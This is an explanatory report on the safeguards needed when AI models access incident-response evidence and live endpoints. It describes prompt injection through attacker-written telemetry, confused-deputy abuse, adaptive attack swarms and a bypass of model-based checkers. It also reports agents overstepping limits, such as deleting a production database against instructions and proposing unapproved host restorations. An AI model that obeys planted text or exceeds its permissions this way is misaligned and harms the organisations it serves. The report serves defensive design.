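# Giving an AI model access to incident-response data and live endpoints: which safeguards must be enforced by the system

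## What the model is connected to and what can go wrong

Incident response is the work of investigating, containing and recovering from a security breach. Security teams now connect AI models to the evidence they collect, and some also connect them to the software that controls the company's computers during an attack. They do this mainly to work faster. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI analysis of a log of more than 17,000 attacker events took hours instead of the usual days.

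Connecting a model to incident-response data and live endpoints can expose passwords, spoil evidence or take working computers offline. Whoever grants this access has to decide which limits must be enforced by software outside the model and which can be set through instructions to the model alone.

### From alert to recovery

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An incident is an event that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of a system, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. The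 guidance divides the response into detecting, responding and recovering. This division replaces a cycle that dates from a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team usually finished handling one within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

A hypothetical company has 2,000 endpoints, the laptops, servers and other computers that its security team monitors and can act on remotely. One of them, an employee's workstation, may be compromised. The first sign comes from a sensor on the workstation, usually part of an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. The sensor records the programs that start and the connections they open, and raises an alert when the pattern looks hostile. Sensors, firewalls and applications send such records, known as telemetry, to a central log store called a security information and event management (SIEM) system. *Large Language Models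 for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how the SIEM puts records from many sources into a common form and applies rules that link them into prioritised alerts. Junior analysts then separate the real alerts from the many false ones and pass serious cases to more experienced colleagues.

Next the team preserves evidence. In its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises federal agencies to capture an image of both memory and disk when an endpoint needs forensic analysis, and to record every item of evidence in a detailed log. An image is a forensic copy that analysts can examine without touching the original machine. Capturing memory is more urgent because running programs and their data disappear from it when the computer shuts down.

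Analysts use all this to build a timeline and work out how the intruder got in, which accounts the intruder now controls and whether any data has left. CISA reserves its playbook for incidents that may prove major and excludes ordinary malware on a single machine, so it matters a great deal whether the intruder has moved beyond the one workstation. To find out, analysts have to examine the other 1,999 endpoints.

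Copying the files and logs from every computer is impractical. The developers of Velociraptor, an open-source forensic platform, estimate that even a basic collection takes several gigabytes per computer, which would come to several terabytes for this company. Velociraptor instead sends a query to the endpoints. Each endpoint searches its own files and logs and returns only the matching records to a central forensic server. An analyst can therefore check whether a certain program has run on any of the company's computers. The same server can also quarantine a computer.

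Containment, or action to stop the attack from spreading, often begins before the analysis is complete. The team might cut the workstation off from the network or block the intruder's accounts. CISA tells responders to weigh the effects on services and evidence first, and to remember that some intruders watch the defenders and change methods once they notice a response. Acting on partial knowledge can alert them, but waiting gives them more time inside the network. The team should move on to eradication only after it has contained the activity, found every route back in and collected all the evidence. Eradication usually means wiping and rebuilding machines, resetting passwords and installing patches. Recovery then returns systems to normal service.

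### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model produces text, and other software has to turn that text into a query or a command. That software usually does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and data to AI models. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its code libraries more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

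In the running example, the company connects a model to its central forensic server. An analyst uses a desktop application to ask the model which programs started on the workstation last night. The application contains an MCP client, which has already fetched a list of tools from an MCP server and passed it to the model. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments, in this case the workstation and the hours of interest. The client sends the call to the MCP server, which logs in to the forensic server with its own credentials, runs the query and returns the result, generally as text. The client adds the result to the model's input, and the model may then answer the analyst or request another call.

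The model, rather than a fixed program, determines the order of these calls. *Intro to MCP Servers for DFIR and SOC Investigations using AI*, by the forensic software vendor Cyber Triage, gives the example of a question about suspicious items on the computer of a user called jdoe. The model might first call a tool that lists user accounts, identify the computer from the result, and then call a second tool to get the suspicious items. The vendor warns that just moving the date to the front of a question could lead the model to use a different tool and give a less detailed answer.

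The model works through the MCP server's account, so it never needs the forensic server's password. That account determines the model's reach, meaning how many systems one action can affect and how important they are. If the account can query 2,000 endpoints, so can the model, even when the analyst has asked about only one.

MCP leaves it to developers to set narrower limits. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that servers "must" check inputs and control access, but only that there "should" be a human who can deny a call. Even the "must" requirements work only if developers follow them. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), US National Security Agency guidance issued two months before this version of the specification, reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely. It also quotes the protocol's own documentation, which says that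 MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The new version tightens authorisation, but a buyer still has to ask what a particular server checks.

The return path has a further weakness. The model receives its instructions, the analyst's question and the output of its tools as one body of text, and it cannot reliably tell commands from evidence. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in data so that a model reading the data treats the text as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. (An agent is a model that plans and carries out a series of actions through tools.) Incident response is exposed to this weakness because the intruder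 on the workstation may have chosen the file names and typed the commands that the sensor recorded. Researchers have tested such attacks on security telemetry.

### Three grants of access

"Access to incident data" can mean very different things, and a decision-maker should find out which is on offer.

The narrowest access is limited to forensic copies. The model reads saved disk and memory images or exported logs and cannot reach a running machine. Hugging Face's analysis of its recorded attacker log worked this way, as does much of the work done on a forensic workstation. For example, SANS Institute's *Find Evil!*, which announces a contest to build incident-response agents, describes Protocol SIFT, a framework that uses MCP to connect agents to more than 200 investigation tools. A mistake can still mislead the team or leak the contents of the copy, but it leaves the company's computers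 running.

The next level of access is live queries, which let the model examine endpoints while they are in use, through a tool such as Velociraptor. This helps the company answer an urgent question, whether the intruder has reached other machines. It also grants more than the word "query" suggests, because Velociraptor's query language can examine almost any aspect of an endpoint or a whole network of endpoints, and a query runs code on the machine it examines. One forensic server may offer both queries and quarantine, so its permission system has to separate examining a machine from acting on it.

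The broadest access also lets the model act on live systems. *Intelligent Incident Response using Response MCP*, a developer's undated demonstration, gives an agent more than 20 response actions through Microsoft's Defender security products. The agent can stop a process, isolate a computer, disable a user's account or force a password reset. In its example, an intruder had used a password-stealing program called Mimikatz in an attack on a database server. The agent handled the attack in 47 seconds without asking anyone for approval.

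Official advice on these grants is divided. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) suggests that AI can correlate alerts with forensic evidence, propose containment and run several response plans in parallel, with human approval for high-impact or state-changing actions. The joint guidance from the six agencies advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out giving an agent even a copy of the workstation's disk, which will almost certainly hold something sensitive. The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model that summarises evidence than for one that isolates computers by itself, so the widest grant is the hardest to justify.

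### Five kinds of harm

Sensitive data can leak under any of the three grants. Disk images and logs contain passwords, private messages and customer records, and if the model runs on a provider's servers, whatever its tools return is sent there. Hugging Face began with commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own hardware. It noted as a second benefit that none of the credentials in the log left its environment. Data can also leak through tools with broad permissions, wherever the model runs. The NSA describes tools for the code-sharing site GitHub that obtained blanket permission to act for a user across public and private repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private content and publish it publicly. A forensic server account with access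 to every endpoint would create the same kind of exposure.

Evidence is easier to destroy than to leak, and a response meant to stop an attack can destroy it. In the Mimikatz demonstration, the agent stopped the malicious processes, quarantined four files and started a full antivirus scan before it collected a forensic package that included memory. By then, whatever those processes had held in memory could have been lost. The demonstration does not report any loss, and a human responder might also have chosen to stop a password thief first. But CISA advises capturing images for preservation because nobody can repeat the capture later. The six agencies also describe a cruder hypothetical case in which an insider asks a patching agent to update all endpoints and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

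Isolating a computer stops an intruder but also stops the computer's legitimate work. The agent in the Mimikatz demonstration declined to isolate the database server, citing immediate business disruption. That choice was defensible, but it was left to the agent, which had access to the isolation tool. Another run or a misleading log entry might have led to a different choice. A separate tool in the same set isolates up to 100 devices in one call, so an agent responding to suspicions about one computer could take all 2,000 of the company's endpoints off the network in twenty calls.

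Remote forensic tools appeal to intruders for the same reasons they appeal to responders. SC Media's *Ransomware spread via Velociraptor DFIR tool abuse* reports a finding by the security firm Cisco Talos that a group known as Storm-2603 installed an old, vulnerable version of Velociraptor on a victim's systems, used it to maintain access and later deployed ransomware. The group brought its own copy of the tool and no AI model was involved, so the case shows what intruders can do with such software but provides little evidence of how often a model would give them access to it. A connected model adds another way in. If injected text could induce the model to send commands through the company's own server, the intruder would not have to install anything or steal a password. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone manipulates a trusted program with higher privileges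 than their own into acting for them. The logs then record the actions under the trusted program's name, which can delay detection.

A model can reach a wrong conclusion without any interference from an attacker and without access to live endpoints. Cyber Triage's software labels some items "bad" and others "suspicious". The "suspicious" label comes from rough scoring rules that often produce false alarms. When the company connected a model to the software, the model tended to treat suspicious items as fact. The developers rewrote the tool's description to call these items leads that need corroboration. The company reports that the change helped, but gives no error rates. In the running example, such a mistake could lead the team to rebuild a healthy server while the intruder remained active elsewhere, or to believe that only the workstation was affected. A team that accepts a wrong conclusion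 may approve a harmful action that it would otherwise have refused.

### Three kinds of safeguard

Safeguards against these harms differ in what happens when the model gets something wrong. An instructed safeguard is a rule in the model's instructions that the model could break. A model-based check is a second AI model that judges each proposed action and can block it, but it can also make mistakes. An enforced safeguard, also called architectural enforcement, is a limit set by permissions or code outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs.

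Cyber Triage's rewritten description is a safeguard that relies on instructing the model. If the company instead gives the MCP server an account without permission to isolate computers, the forensic server will reject any isolation request the model makes.

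## Deciding which safeguards must be enforced

Suppose the company in the running example requires its response team to collect the evidence on a host (any computer on the network) before restoring it. Restoring a host usually involves wiping it, which destroys the intruder's traces. The company wants the model to follow the same rule and could use any of the three kinds of safeguard.

### One rule, three safeguards

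The easiest option is to add the rule to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any question. The model will usually comply, but if it proposes a restoration anyway, nothing stops the call. It may do so because it overlooked the rule in a long prompt, wrongly concluded that the evidence was complete, or followed text that the intruder planted in a log. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. One of her examples is a coding agent that deleted a live production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

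The company could instead have a second model review each proposed restoration against the case notes. A reviewing model can catch problems that a simple rule would miss, such as a disk image taken from the wrong computer. The review adds a model call and some delay to every action, and it still misses some harmful actions. The second model may also make the same mistakes as the first, since both may read the same planted text. Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself, and describes an attack called FragFuse that got past three published model-based checkers.

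With an enforced safeguard, the response server checks its own records for a completed disk and memory collection from that computer. If it finds none, it rejects the restoration, whatever reasons the model gives. This check can also fail, because the records may list a collection as complete when it stopped halfway, or the model may have another route to the same result, such as a general command tool that can wipe a disk. If the model can edit the records, it can pass the check without collecting anything. The company also has to pay someone to build and maintain the check, which will reject some restorations that should go ahead, for example when a disk has failed and there is nothing left to collect.

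These options can be combined. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) notes that keeping a rule in the prompt can be useful even after code enforces it, because the model can then choose a permitted action straight away instead of hitting an error. The company therefore has to decide whether the instruction alone is enough.

### SOCpilot: the same rules as text and as code

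*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology, tested this on 200 closed cases from the security team of a financial-sector organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each drafted two response plans per case, one without the organisation's policy rules in the prompt and one with them, for a total of 800 plans. The models proposed steps for an analyst to review and could not carry them out.

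Each plan was a list drawn from five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host, reset administrator passwords, block an outside address and restore a host. Two of the four rules required approval, one for restoring a host and one for isolating it. The third required evidence collection before restoration, and the fourth required isolation when telemetry showed a certain kind of remote-control connection.

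A verifier, an ordinary program with no model inside it, then corrected the plans. For example, suppose a plan contains only "restore host" and the case file contains no approval. The verifier inserts evidence collection before the restoration, then deletes the restoration because it lacks approval. The analyst receives a record of both corrections and a plan whose only step is to collect evidence. The same plan and case file always produce the same result.

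Without the policy text, 36% of Claude's plans and 54% of GPT's broke at least one rule. With the text, Claude's rate rose to 87% and GPT's fell to 47%, though the researchers consider GPT's change barely detectable. Almost all of Claude's increase came from unapproved restorations, which rose from 65 to 173. The researchers do not identify a cause, but the rules about restoring hosts may have made the model more likely to propose restoring them. Across all 800 plans, the verifier deleted 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). The plans covered 74% to 81% of the steps analysts had taken in the same cases, and the deletions did not lower that coverage.

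These results come from one institution, and only the two approval rules were ever triggered. No plan restored a host before collecting evidence, so the study does not show how well either an instruction or a verifier prevents this. The definition of a violation is also strict. A model could return only a list of actions, with no way to mark one as "subject to your approval", so even suggesting a restoration to the analyst counted as a violation. The analysts had no violations in 200 cases, but this may be partly due to how their approvals were determined. The released data contained no approval logs, so the researchers inferred approvals from a mapping of recorded tasks to actions.

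The verifier removes violations by construction, so their disappearance is not a finding. The deletions also left coverage unchanged, which is more informative but weaker evidence than it looks. The analysts' records contained no restorations, so deleting restorations could not reduce the overlap with them. An organisation that sometimes needs a quick restoration might lose something that this study could not measure. Holding the actions for approval instead of deleting them would avoid that loss, and coverage also stayed the same when the researchers tried it.

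The study is still good evidence against relying on the prompt. The same text reduced violations in one model and increased them in another, so a company cannot assume that writing a rule down will reduce them. It would have to measure the effect on its own model and repeat the measurement after every upgrade.

### Four conditions that favour enforcement

Enforcing every rule would be expensive and would get in the responders' way. Four conditions make enforcement more worthwhile:

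1. An adversary can influence what the model reads.
2. The loss would be large or irreversible.
3. Software can decide from the proposed action alone whether it breaks the rule.
4. Blocking or delaying legitimate work costs less than the harm avoided.

An adversary will look for whatever weakness a model has. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was trying to extract secrets embedded in the system. Code can easily spot a known secret, but it may not enforce other rules as reliably.

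This condition is hardest to apply to a model that reads only trusted material, because such a model still makes mistakes. In a test with medical records, Hong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules in its prompt. In 23% of ordinary tasks, and in 62% of tasks where the user tried to manipulate it, the model broke rules that code could have enforced. Enforcement can therefore be worthwhile even without an adversary, if the potential loss is large enough. A model used in incident response rarely reads only trusted material, because the intruder may have written part of the evidence, even on a forensic copy.

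Small, reversible steps can also add up to large losses. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that repeatedly induces an agent to restart a service. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service down. In the running example, isolating one workstation interrupts an employee's work for a few hours, while isolating all 2,000 endpoints would stop the company. A rule applied to each isolation separately would not distinguish these cases, so the company should also enforce a limit on the total number of isolated endpoints. RATION, a system for controlling agents, enforces limits on totals by keeping running counts, for instance to limit an agent to three emails in one task.

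The restoration rule is a hard case for the third condition because a request to restore a workstation does not show whether anyone has collected the evidence. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, explain that ordinary access control cannot handle such rules because it checks who is acting and what type of action they propose, but not what happened before. They propose a small record that the system updates after each step. For the restoration rule, one yes-or-no entry per computer for each incident is enough, provided that the collection software writes it and the model cannot. The third condition should therefore allow code to consult a trustworthy record as well as the proposed action.

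Such a record does not help when the decision to allow a command depends entirely on its purpose. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that retrieves stored passwords and keys from a cluster of servers, which an engineer might run to fix a fault and a thief might run to steal them. Code can restrict where the output goes or require approval first, but it cannot determine the purpose from the command itself.

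Other rules need judgement. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other 33 concerned tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. The rule "Isolate a computer only if the evidence of compromise is convincing" also depends on common sense.

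The company has two ways to handle that rule. It can substitute a cruder rule that code can check, such as "without approval, isolate no more than one workstation per incident, and never a server". This will sometimes be too strict and sometimes too lax, but the company will know in advance what the system permits. Or it can leave the judgement to a person and enforce only the approval gate. Code then guarantees that the model cannot act before someone has decided, but not that the decision is good. A model-based check could replace the person where mistakes do little harm. When a mistake would be irreversible, the company should prefer the person or the cruder rule.

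The last condition is hardest to judge during an attack, when delay also does harm. Suppose ransomware starts encrypting the suspect workstation at three in the morning. If isolation needs approval, the encryption continues until someone responds. Wrongly isolating one workstation is minor by comparison, so requiring approval would probably do more harm than good. The company could let the model isolate a single workstation without approval and enforce only the limit on the total number isolated. The right safeguard can change with an action's reach, though, because mistakenly isolating a server that handles everyone's logins could stop work across the company.

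### Putting numbers on the comparison

The four conditions can be combined into one comparison. Let n be the number of opportunities for a harm each year and L the loss each time it happens. Let p be the probability that an opportunity leads to the harm without enforcement, and q the probability with enforcement. The expected yearly loss is npL without enforcement and nqL with it. If enforcement costs c a year, including the legitimate work that it blocks or delays, it is worth having when

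n(p − q)L > c

An adversary raises p, and q stays low when code can reliably check the rule. L is the size of the loss, and c includes the harm from obstructing legitimate work.

The following numbers are illustrative. The company handles 20 hostile cases a year. Without enforcement, an attack through the model succeeds in 0.4% of them, and with enforcement in almost none. Enforcement costs $60,000 a year. If the attacker could use the model to run code on all 2,000 endpoints, the loss might be $5 million. Preventing this is worth 20 × 0.004 × $5,000,000 = $400,000 a year, well above the cost. If the attacker could only make the model wrongly close a support ticket as a duplicate, with a loss of $200, prevention is worth $16 a year, so an instruction to the model is enough.

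At these rates, enforcement breaks even when the loss is $750,000. The conclusion for the ticket holds even if every attack succeeds, because the yearly loss would be only $4,000. For code execution, the company should expect 0.08 successful attacks a year, or about one every twelve years. In most years the safeguard will appear to have prevented nothing, so it will be easy to cut from the budget. A company that could not survive a $5 million loss should be willing to pay more than the average loss would justify.

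Testers can easily underestimate p, because an intruder needs only the best available attack and they may have tried weaker ones. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind demonstrated this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, using 100 scenarios in which text planted in a tool's output was meant to make a model call an unrelated tool. Sixteen AI agents shared notes as they searched for wording that worked, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. When the agents ran on weaker Gemini models, the target model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in every scenario for the first 150 attempts. When the agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the target resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after 320. A company that had tested with only 150 attempts by the weaker attackers would have estimated p at zero.

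The table shows how much the yearly value of enforcement changes with p, again for 20 cases a year and with q at zero.

| p | Code execution on all endpoints (L = $5 million) | Wrongly closed ticket (L = $200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $400,000 | $16 |
| 13% | $13 million | $520 |
| 34% | $34 million | $1,360 |

The company can't treat the two higher rates as forecasts, because the researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, chose mostly harmless target actions and let the attacker see the result of each attempt. An intruder may get only one chance against the company's system, although someone with access to the same model could practise elsewhere. Even so, the results show that a reassuring test can understate the risk by a large factor, and that the decision about the ticket would be the same despite such an error.

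Published rates also depend on how the attack arrives and how often the attacker can try. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. The second figure is more relevant to telemetry. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts in a more general test.

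*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest that drew 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. The rate per case can be higher, because an intruder can plant many pieces of text in one case. If an intruder planted 50 pieces, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 22% of the time.

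Past estimates of p have also proved too low. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Models have become harder to fool since then, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) acknowledges when discussing an experiment in which 6,000 attempts failed. He still advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack could succeed where those attempts failed.

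The other probability, q, can be very small but is never zero. Code stops an action only if every route to that action passes through the code. Kaptein and colleagues call this condition "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant", since an agent that can run programs may write one that calls a tool directly. Administrators also misconfigure permissions, and intruders steal credentials. The policy may also be wrong. In Du and colleagues' system, code enforces the limits, but a language model extracts many of them from the user's request, and some limits only prompt the agent to reconsider. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the system reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%.

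In the running example, preventing code execution would still be worth $300,000 a year if q were 0.1%. But if an overlooked route raised q to 0.4%, the company would spend $60,000 a year for no benefit.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

Government advice is similar. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six agencies, including ASD's ACSC, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre. The guidance limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. For high-impact actions, it recommends credentials that the system issues when they are needed. It also recommends that the system check authorisation at every request, because a system that checks only at start-up may keep accepting a permission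 that should have expired.

In the running example, the model's account could start with permission only to query the suspect workstation. If a responder approved isolation, the server would issue a credential that worked only for isolating that computer and expired once the task was complete. A planted instruction to isolate the other 1,999 computers would then fail even if the model tried to follow it.

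The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. They recommend requiring approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Restoring a host would clearly need approval too. The system should hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and when a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and refer it to a person.

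The agencies advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is close to estimating L and p. But they list enforced limits alongside prompt-injection filters and secondary checking agents, and give no test results or costs to show which matter most. Their clearest statement of priorities is to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains, which means accepting a higher c to avoid a large L. A company with a small security team and a fast-moving intruder may find this advice hard to follow, because slower containment can also cause large losses.

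### Whether fixed rules block useful work

Many engineers object that fixed rules are brittle. An investigation is hard to plan, since a log entry at the tenth step may point to a computer that nobody had thought about, and rules written in advance could block the query that the case needs. Du and colleagues argue similarly that most current defences restrict what agents may do, which can make agents substantially less useful on complex, open-ended tasks.

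Hong and colleagues found no such loss in narrower work. They ran their three agents with and without code that enforced the rules, keeping the rules in the prompt both times. Without the code, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the task. With it, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed rose from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant, and from 59% to 67% for medical records with the same set of tools. For the airline agent, it rose from 68% to 70%, which could be chance. They suggest that blocking a call helped because the error message identified the rule the agent had broken, so the agent could try something else.

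Booking flights and adjusting car settings are much more predictable than investigating an intrusion, so this does not fully answer the objection. But an investigation is open-ended mainly in what the model needs to examine. Far fewer actions change a computer, and SOCpilot's catalogue had only five. The company can enforce strict rules on those actions and let the model choose what to examine next, within any limits the company sets on reading. For behaviour that is unusual but not forbidden, the company could use a softer measure from RATION, which pauses an agent that makes more calls than 95% of similar past runs and prompts it to reconsider.

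Some enforced rules will still block necessary actions in an emergency. Hospitals have long had this problem with patient records, and Baracaldo describes their solution, known as "break the glass", which lets an emergency room doctor open the chart of a patient who is not normally theirs. The company could likewise let a named responder override the evidence check when a disk has failed, with the server recording who did so and why. The model must not be able to invoke the override itself, or the rule would again depend on the model's compliance.

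## Limiting what evidence the model can read

A model can leak a password without changing any computer, so rules about isolating and restoring hosts do not protect the evidence. The company also has to limit what data the model can read and where that data can go.

### What the evidence contains

A forensic copy of the suspect workstation contains whatever the employee and the computer stored, and the intruder's traces are a small part of it. Memory is often the most sensitive part, because running programs keep usable passwords, encryption keys and session tokens there. A session token lets its holder use an account without logging in again. The disk holds private messages, browsing history and documents. A personnel manager's disk could hold sick notes and disciplinary files, a company lawyer's could hold legally privileged advice, and a support engineer's may hold copies of data that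 belongs to several customers.

Deleted material may also survive. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025), investigators captured a computer's memory before and after deleting chats, then searched the captures for chat content and deleted data. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) warns that chats with AI models can contain medical, financial or proprietary information that the user believed was confidential.

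Logs can reveal user IDs, network addresses, computer names and the layout of a company's network, according to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis with language models. They may also record a password that an administrator typed in a command.

Responders cannot avoid collecting this material, because a memory capture copies everything in memory. They can still restrict access to the full copy and give the model only part of it.

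### Where the model runs

A provider's hosted service gives the company the strongest models and requires no special hardware, but the provider receives everything the model reads.

The company could instead rent computers from a cloud firm and run an open-weight model on them. The model's developer then receives no data, but the company still depends on the cloud firm's security and on its own settings. If the company buys a hosted model through a cloud firm, the model developer's data-retention rules may still apply.

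Running the model on the company's own hardware avoids sending evidence to an outside model provider. But *LLM4Log* points out that the company then has to secure the model server and protect the stored prompts, retrieved documents and outputs. Open-weight models also tend to be less capable than the best hosted ones, and a company with modest hardware may have to use an even smaller model. If a weaker model misses the link to a second compromised server, that could do more harm than the leak the company avoided.

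GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face ran, was good enough to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. This is only one case, and Hugging Face published no comparison with a hosted model. The company should test candidate models on one of its own past incidents before choosing.

Ordinary forensic software can extract the list of running programs and connections from a memory image, so no model needs to read the raw image. A local model could then handle sensitive records, while a hosted model handles a filtered timeline.

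### What the provider keeps

According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Customers can apply for "zero data retention", which excludes their content from these logs. Even with approval, OpenAI's hosted agents, uploaded files and vector stores (searchable document collections) keep data until the customer deletes it. An incident-response product might well use all of these, so the company using the product has to ask which features it calls. Data sent to another firm's MCP server falls under that firm's retention policy.

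Anthropic tightened its data retention rules for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 June 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period on every platform, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, with exceptions for some eligible organisations. Anthropic retains conversations because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default no employee can read them, but an automated flag can lead to human review and longer storage. Incident evidence probably raises the chance of a flag, since it is full of the commands that misuse detectors look for.

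Both providers have since developed ways to monitor for misuse while the customer holds the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing activity in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems scan it and alert the customer, and Anthropic's staff do not need to review it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported the system's public beta on 24 November. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, in which OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected misuse.

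These arrangements remove much of the retention risk, but the provider's computers still process the evidence. The arrangements also create another collection of sensitive text in the company's cloud. An intruder with stolen cloud credentials might be able to read it, so the company should keep it under an account separate from its everyday systems.

### Access to one case

Wherever the model runs, it should be able to open only the evidence for the current case. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing this outside the model. When an investigation starts, software creates a record that lists the analyst's role, the data and tools in scope, and an expiry time. The system refuses any search or tool call that doesn't include this record. When one component passes the record to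 another, it may narrow the scope but not broaden it.

For the workstation, the record might cover that computer's evidence and its user's logins over the past 14 days, and expire after 24 hours. If the model requested the finance director's mailbox, the evidence server would refuse.

A strict scope can delay the investigation because intruders can move to computers outside it. If the logs show a connection from the workstation to a file server, a responder has to add the server to the case before the model can read its records. The company can reduce the delay by allowing a few narrow queries across all 2,000 endpoints. A query that returns only the names of computers that have run a certain program reveals little about their users.

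Fatouros and colleagues also have the model's findings cite evidence by reference, such as a record number, instead of copying it, so that reports do not spread the record's contents into tickets, dashboards and audit logs. Their design has not been tested in production. Case limits also leave one large gap, because the passwords in the workstation's own memory are within scope.

### Removing or replacing sensitive fields

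Redacting every name and address would hide much of this material, but it would also remove evidence needed to trace the attack. If the same internal address appears in the workstation's log and the file server's log, an analyst can infer that the intruder moved between them. With both addresses redacted, the analyst can't see that they match.

Replacing each sensitive value with a consistent pseudonym hides the value but lets the model follow it from log to log. *AnonLFI 2.0* (Kapelinski, Lautert and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for incident-response teams that computes each pseudonym from the value and a secret key, so the same address always gets the same pseudonym. An authorised person with the key can recover the original value through a separate program that records each use.

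The key matters because IPv4, the older and still common internet address format, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Without a key, anyone could compute the code for every address and look for a match. The tool's first version had this weakness.

That first version found 97.38% of the sensitive items in 763 real incidents. Kapelinski and colleagues then tried the new version on two harder documents. In a vulnerability scan, it found 41 of 48 items (85.42%) and missed a credential in an unusual format. In a report with a screenshot, it found only 13 of 21 (61.9%), partly because the text-recognition software misread a computer name against a dark background. It replaced nothing by mistake in either document, but the researchers had corrected such errors on the same scan beforehand. Two documents are too few to predict performance elsewhere, but they show how much the rate depends on the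 format.

An overall rate can also hide the most serious misses. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) found that network addresses made up roughly 95% of the distinct personal values in a set of security logs being prepared for testing AI investigators. A filter that caught every address and nothing else would score about 95% on such data. *SDLog* (2025) reports that research on anonymising logs has focused on addresses and given little attention to computer names and file paths, which often contain a person's name.

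Free text is even harder to redact. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested 11 language models on 514 emails and essays, each with a policy that defined what was sensitive. A fact counted as removed only if a reader could no longer infer it. The best model at removal, GPT-5-mini, rewrote each text twice and removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts, but preserved only 37.6% of the others. Masking keywords preserved 73% to 85% of the harmless facts but removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive ones. These results are a reason to withhold emails and documents altogether rather than try to redact them, although newer models may do better and a password is easier to find than an implied business plan.

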